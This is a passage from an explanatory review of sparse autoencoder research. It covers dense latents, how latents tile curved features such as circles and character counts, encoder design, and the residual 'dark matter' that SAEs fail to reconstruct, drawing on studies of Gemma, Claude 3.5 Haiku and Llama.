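| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs between texts | Over 75% of changes under steering go the right way | Steering |
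| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Over 20% of encoder weight in those directions | Removal |
| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share it | None |
| Meaningful words | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word type predicts activity with an AUC above 0.75 | None |
| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine above 0.75 | None |

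The nullspace latents have the clearest mechanism. The last step of a language model multiplies the residual stream vector by a matrix to produce a score for each possible next token. Some directions barely affect these scores but account for much of the vector's length. About 40% of the dense latents at layer 25 read from such directions.

Length matters because the model rescales the whole vector before computing the scores. Suppose the part that affects the scores has length 3 and the inert part has length 4, so the whole vector has length 5. Rescaling the vector to length 1 shrinks the part that affects the scores to 0.6. Without the inert part, it would be 1, which would increase the gaps between the scores by two-thirds and make the prediction more confident. A model can therefore use an inert direction to control its confidence. When Sun and colleagues removed the information along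 one pair of nullspace latents, the next-token probabilities became more concentrated. The effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling factor fixed, as expected if these latents act through rescaling. Some other nullspace latents had almost no effect.

The context-binding latents are harder to interpret. One pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test such pairs, the researchers had the model continue a text normally, and then with the activation pushed towards each latent in turn. A judge model compared the continuations with passages from the same text where each latent had been active. For several pairs in the middle layers, most changes in the judge's verdict were in the expected direction. When the comparison passages came from other texts, the judge rated 53 to 80% of cases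 unclear, compared with 2 to 5% when they came from the same text.

This is consistent with the direction marking whichever topic is current. It is also consistent with the direction representing an abstract property that people and judge models can't identify, a possibility Sun and colleagues do not rule out.

The evidence that the position latents represent position is only correlational. The interpretation is supported by the fact that latents that track paragraphs ignored line breaks the researchers had inserted only for formatting. It also makes sense for a position signal to be dense, since every token has a position.

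These classes cover less than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues think some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even a real dense signal may not correspond to individual latents, because dense latents are active together so often that many choices of axes reconstruct the activations equally well.

### A circle with more and more latents

A signal can be present on every token without producing any dense latents. Suppose a model represents a continuous quantity, such as the time of day, as a point on a unit circle, with the data spread evenly around it. Suppose also that an SAE has n latents evenly spaced around this circle.

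Two neighbouring latents are enough to reconstruct any point exactly. Let δ = 2π/n be the angle between neighbours, and let θ be the angle from one latent to the point. The two latent values are

sin(δ − θ)/sin δ  and  sin θ/sin δ

Their sum is cos(θ − δ/2)/cos(δ/2). Averaged over all the points, this gives

mean L1 cost = (n/π) tan(π/n)

| Latents | Firing rate of each | Mean L1 cost | Error if only one latent may be active |
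| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 50% | 1.273 | 18.2% |
| 8 | 25% | 1.055 | 5.0% |
| 16 | 12.5% | 1.013 | 1.3% |
| 32 | 6.25% | 1.003 | 0.3% |

Every row has the same data and an average of two active latents, but the firing rate halves whenever the number of latents doubles. With more than 20 latents, none is dense by the 10% rule. A wide dictionary can therefore produce low firing rates even when the signal is always present.

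The L1 penalty encourages splitting the circle into narrower pieces, because the penalty is slightly smaller for them. Most of that reduction comes from going from four latents to eight. The last column shows the incentive under a tight limit on active latents. When only one latent can be active for the circle at a time, each latent's firing rate is 1/n instead of 2/n, and narrower pieces reduce the reconstruction error. A straight line has only two directions, so splitting it further has no such benefit, and its two latents stay as dense as their thresholds allow.

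### Tiling at the expense of rarer features

Researchers call this division of a curve among latents tiling. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) studied features whose values lie on a curve or surface instead of along one direction, which they call feature manifolds. They trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points from a circle and observed tiling directly. The loss could keep falling as the number of latents tiling the circle grew into the dozens.

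They worry that an SAE might use its latents to tile a few common curves more finely and never learn rarer features. They modelled training as a choice of how many latents, nᵢ, to give each feature i. The i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and n latents reduce the loss on any feature to n^−β. The total loss is lowest when adding one more latent to any feature would reduce it by the same amount, which makes nᵢ proportional to the feature's frequency to the power 1/(1+β).

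If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size. If β is smaller, the number of features found grows as the dictionary size to the power (1+β)/(1+α). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, doubling the dictionary raises the number of features found by about 62%. In one simulation where a single feature was curved and the rest were ordinary, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

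Nobody knows α and β for real models. Michaud and colleagues suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7, because the firing rates in two Gemma Scope autoencoders fall roughly as rank to the power −0.57 or −0.74. But the exponent in their formula is 1 + α, so those slopes would make α negative. If firing rates matched feature frequencies, the slopes would suggest the harmless case, but the match is doubtful because tiling itself changes the firing rates.

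Their check of the directions in real dictionaries is more useful. Fine tiling should produce live latents that point in nearly the same direction. In Gemma Scope autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had a very close neighbour; in some of these dictionaries, 10 to 100 had one with a cosine above 0.97. In the dictionary they examined more closely, every such neighbour was dead, meaning that it never activated in a sample of more than 250 million tokens. Neighbouring latents spaced evenly on a circle reach a cosine of 0.97 when there are 26 of them, so that dictionary probably contains no circle tiled that finely. This test would not detect coarser tiling, or tiling of a curve that bends through many dimensions.

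### How the encoder limits tiling

Tiling also stopped early when Michaud and colleagues let the strength of the feature vary, drawing points at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the centre instead of exactly 1. The loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They consider this data more realistic and treat the result as the strongest argument against their own concern.

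The shape of the encoder's boundaries probably explains the difference. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. A boundary at distance 0.9 from the centre cuts off a 52-degree arc of a circle of radius 1 and a 127-degree arc of a circle of radius 2, and it misses a circle of radius 0.5. Narrow tiles that suit one signal strength, or radius, therefore fail at others. Four latents along the axes, with no threshold, work at every strength.

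TopK keeps only the latents with the largest values. Apart from the effect of offsets, doubling a feature's strength doubles every latent's value, so TopK keeps the same ones. If a TopK autoencoder can use only one active latent for the circle, finer tiling reduces its error at every strength, as the last column of the table shows. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU, so their reassuring result may not apply to TopK.

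Flat boundaries also work poorly when a concept depends on strength. In a two-dimensional test, Hindupur and colleagues placed some clusters of points close to the centre, where no straight line could separate them from the others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of at most 0.5 on one of these clusters, compared with 1 on a cluster that a line could separate. A latent active on its own cluster and two others of the same size would score exactly 0.5. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), their summary for a wider audience, makes the stronger claim that a latent never activates for a concept outside its geometric bounds. The experiment supports the milder claim that latents respond to the concept but also to its neighbours.

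TopK had difficulty when features differed in dimension. Hindupur and colleagues generated clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, and TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was greater than the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU could activate more latents for the larger clusters. L0 therefore depends on both the number of active features and their dimensions. Eighty active latents could represent 80 one-dimensional features or 20 four-dimensional features.

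Their own design, SpaDE, measures an activation's distance from stored example points and can use a different number of latents for each input. It separated the clusters almost perfectly. It also did well on a vision model and on a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, but they did not test it on a large language model.

### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Large language models contain curved features. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens without layout information, so it has to count the characters since the last break and compare that count with the width of earlier lines. In one example with lines of about 50 characters, the current line has room for "tin" but not "aluminum".

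The researchers averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95% of their variance. In a dictionary of 10 million latents, ten latents covered this curve, each responding to a range of counts. For most counts, two were active at once, as in the circle example. The latents for longer lines covered wider ranges of counts.

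A linear regression could still predict the count from the activations with an R² of 0.985, so an accurate linear probe doesn't show that a model stores a quantity along one direction. Gurnee and colleagues explain that a single direction would work badly because, with 150 counts along one line, either neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart or the largest would need enormous values.

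Two interventions support the claim that the model uses the curve. Removing the subspace substantially raised the prediction error only when the next token was a line break. In the aluminum example, where the count was 42, the researchers replaced the position on the curve with the average for other counts, which changed whether the model predicted a break.

The model also operates on the curve as a whole. One attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, rotates the curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The head responds strongly when the line is almost full. A researcher can describe this as interactions among many latents or as one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues regard both descriptions as true but call the extra pieces in the latent description a "complexity tax". They began their search with the latents, after direct probing failed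 because they did not yet know which quantities to look for.

The character count also provides evidence against unlimited tiling. In the circle example, more latents mean narrower pieces, but three dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line fixes where the tiles begin. Noise may also contribute, since probes typically missed the count by about five characters, so much narrower tiles would add little. The larger dictionaries still showed some splitting, with three latents that covered roughly 20 to 45 characters but responded differently to the width of the line.

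### Years, days and colours in Llama

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined several curved features in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, including age, temperature, years, colours and days of the week. Moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's answers smoothly, so the points in between also affect its answers.

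They then asked how five SAE designs represent these curves. In the ideal case, which they call capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the space containing the curve and stays in use along its whole length. In shattering, each latent covers a different section of the curve. Dilution is a mixture of the two, with many overlapping latents and no compact group.

For each curve, they added latents one at a time, choosing whichever explained the most remaining variance. The total variance explained kept rising well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions the curve occupied, so they concluded that current SAEs dilute curved features. A few extra latents are unavoidable, because latent values cannot be negative, so a curve around the origin can need up to two latents per dimension.

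The latents did not always each cover a single range of neighbouring values. For calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some latents that were active every ten years, according to the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade. Looking at one of these latents alone would not show that the model arranges years along a curve.

Bhalla and colleagues think that tiling could explain some of the disagreement between separately trained dictionaries. On the circle, rotating all the latents by the same angle leaves the loss unchanged, so two training runs need not learn the same set. But with four or more evenly spaced latents, every direction is within 45 degrees of one of them, close enough to count as a match under the usual cosine threshold of 0.7. The explanation therefore works better for features that have more dimensions or are tiled by fewer latents.

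To find which latents belong to the same curve, Bhalla and colleagues used the Ising model from physics. They recorded each latent as sᵢ = 1 when active and −1 when not, and fitted

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The term hᵢ absorbs how often a latent is active in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two latents tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for the others. Strong couplings of either sign suggest a shared curve.

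In a small test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, the couplings separated the groups clearly, but the similarity of the latents' directions did not. The method also recovered temperature, colours and political bias without labels, and found one structure that nobody had specified, for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. The researchers still call such grouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the couplings.

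### Sparsity that changes through a text

A signal can also be dense because it builds up over a passage. The usual SAE objective does not account for this build-up, but *Priors in Time* found that activations occupy more dimensions later in a text. In a null comparison, an artificial signal whose statistics stayed constant through the sequence showed almost no rise, which supports this finding.

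The study also proves that if activations near some point can vary in m independent directions and the SAE may use at most m latents at once, it can reach a low error only by using different sets of latents for activations that are very close together. The simplest case is the circle with one active latent. Activations on the circle vary along only one dimension, but the SAE still has to switch latents as a point moves around it.

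As an alternative, the researchers proposed Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into two parts. It predicts one part from earlier tokens, with no sparsity limit. It encodes the rest under an ordinary SAE rule, so only new information has to be sparse. This resembles the sums of sparse and dense signals that Chernozhukov and colleagues studied in regression.

On Gemma-2-2B, the method reconstructed web text about as well as ordinary SAEs, explaining 79% of the variance, the same as BatchTopK. Good reconstruction by a sparse code therefore does not rule out a description with a large dense part. However, the new method also uses information from earlier tokens, which BatchTopK does not have.

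The predicted part supplied about 80% of the reconstruction's length but explained only 17% of the variance, against 66% for the sparse part. This suggests that much of the predicted part is a nearly constant vector. But it tracked slow changes better than ordinary SAEs did. Its similarity to the slowly changing half of the signal was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for ordinary SAEs. In stories, it gave similar codes to tokens from the same event, while ordinary SAEs mostly grouped tokens by the word itself.

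### What the reconstruction leaves out

The dictionary may miss some signals entirely. Interpretability researchers call the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct "dark matter", as in the title of *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. Michaud and colleagues write that it may exist because activations contain a huge number of features too rare for the SAE to learn, or because SAEs assume the wrong kind of structure.

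An SAE would be especially likely to miss a dense signal spread over many directions. Suppose 80 active latents explain 85% of the variance, or about 1% each. If a dense signal accounts for another 10% but is spread evenly over 500 directions, each direction has 0.02%. A latent for one of these directions would usually explain about a fiftieth as much variance as a latent already in use, so the SAE would leave nearly all of the signal in the error. Dense latents therefore reveal only dense signals concentrated in a few directions.

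The source of the error cannot be identified from its size. A wider dictionary should steadily reduce error caused by rare features, but in Michaud and colleagues' model, tiling common curves more finely also makes the loss fall as a power of dictionary size. The power law that Gao and colleagues fitted to the reconstruction error could therefore come from learning new features, dividing old ones, or both. Error that remains however wide the dictionary becomes is harder to attribute to rare features, so Gao and colleagues' suggestion of a denser component is plausible.

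Part of what SAEs fail to reconstruct is useful information. Smith and colleagues' probes for harmful intent did worse on SAE reconstructions than on the original activations, particularly on new kinds of text. Researchers could test directly for dense signals by applying Sun and colleagues' approach to the reconstruction error. They would remove the error's largest principal components from the activations and measure how much the language model's predictions change, using random directions with the same variance as a control.
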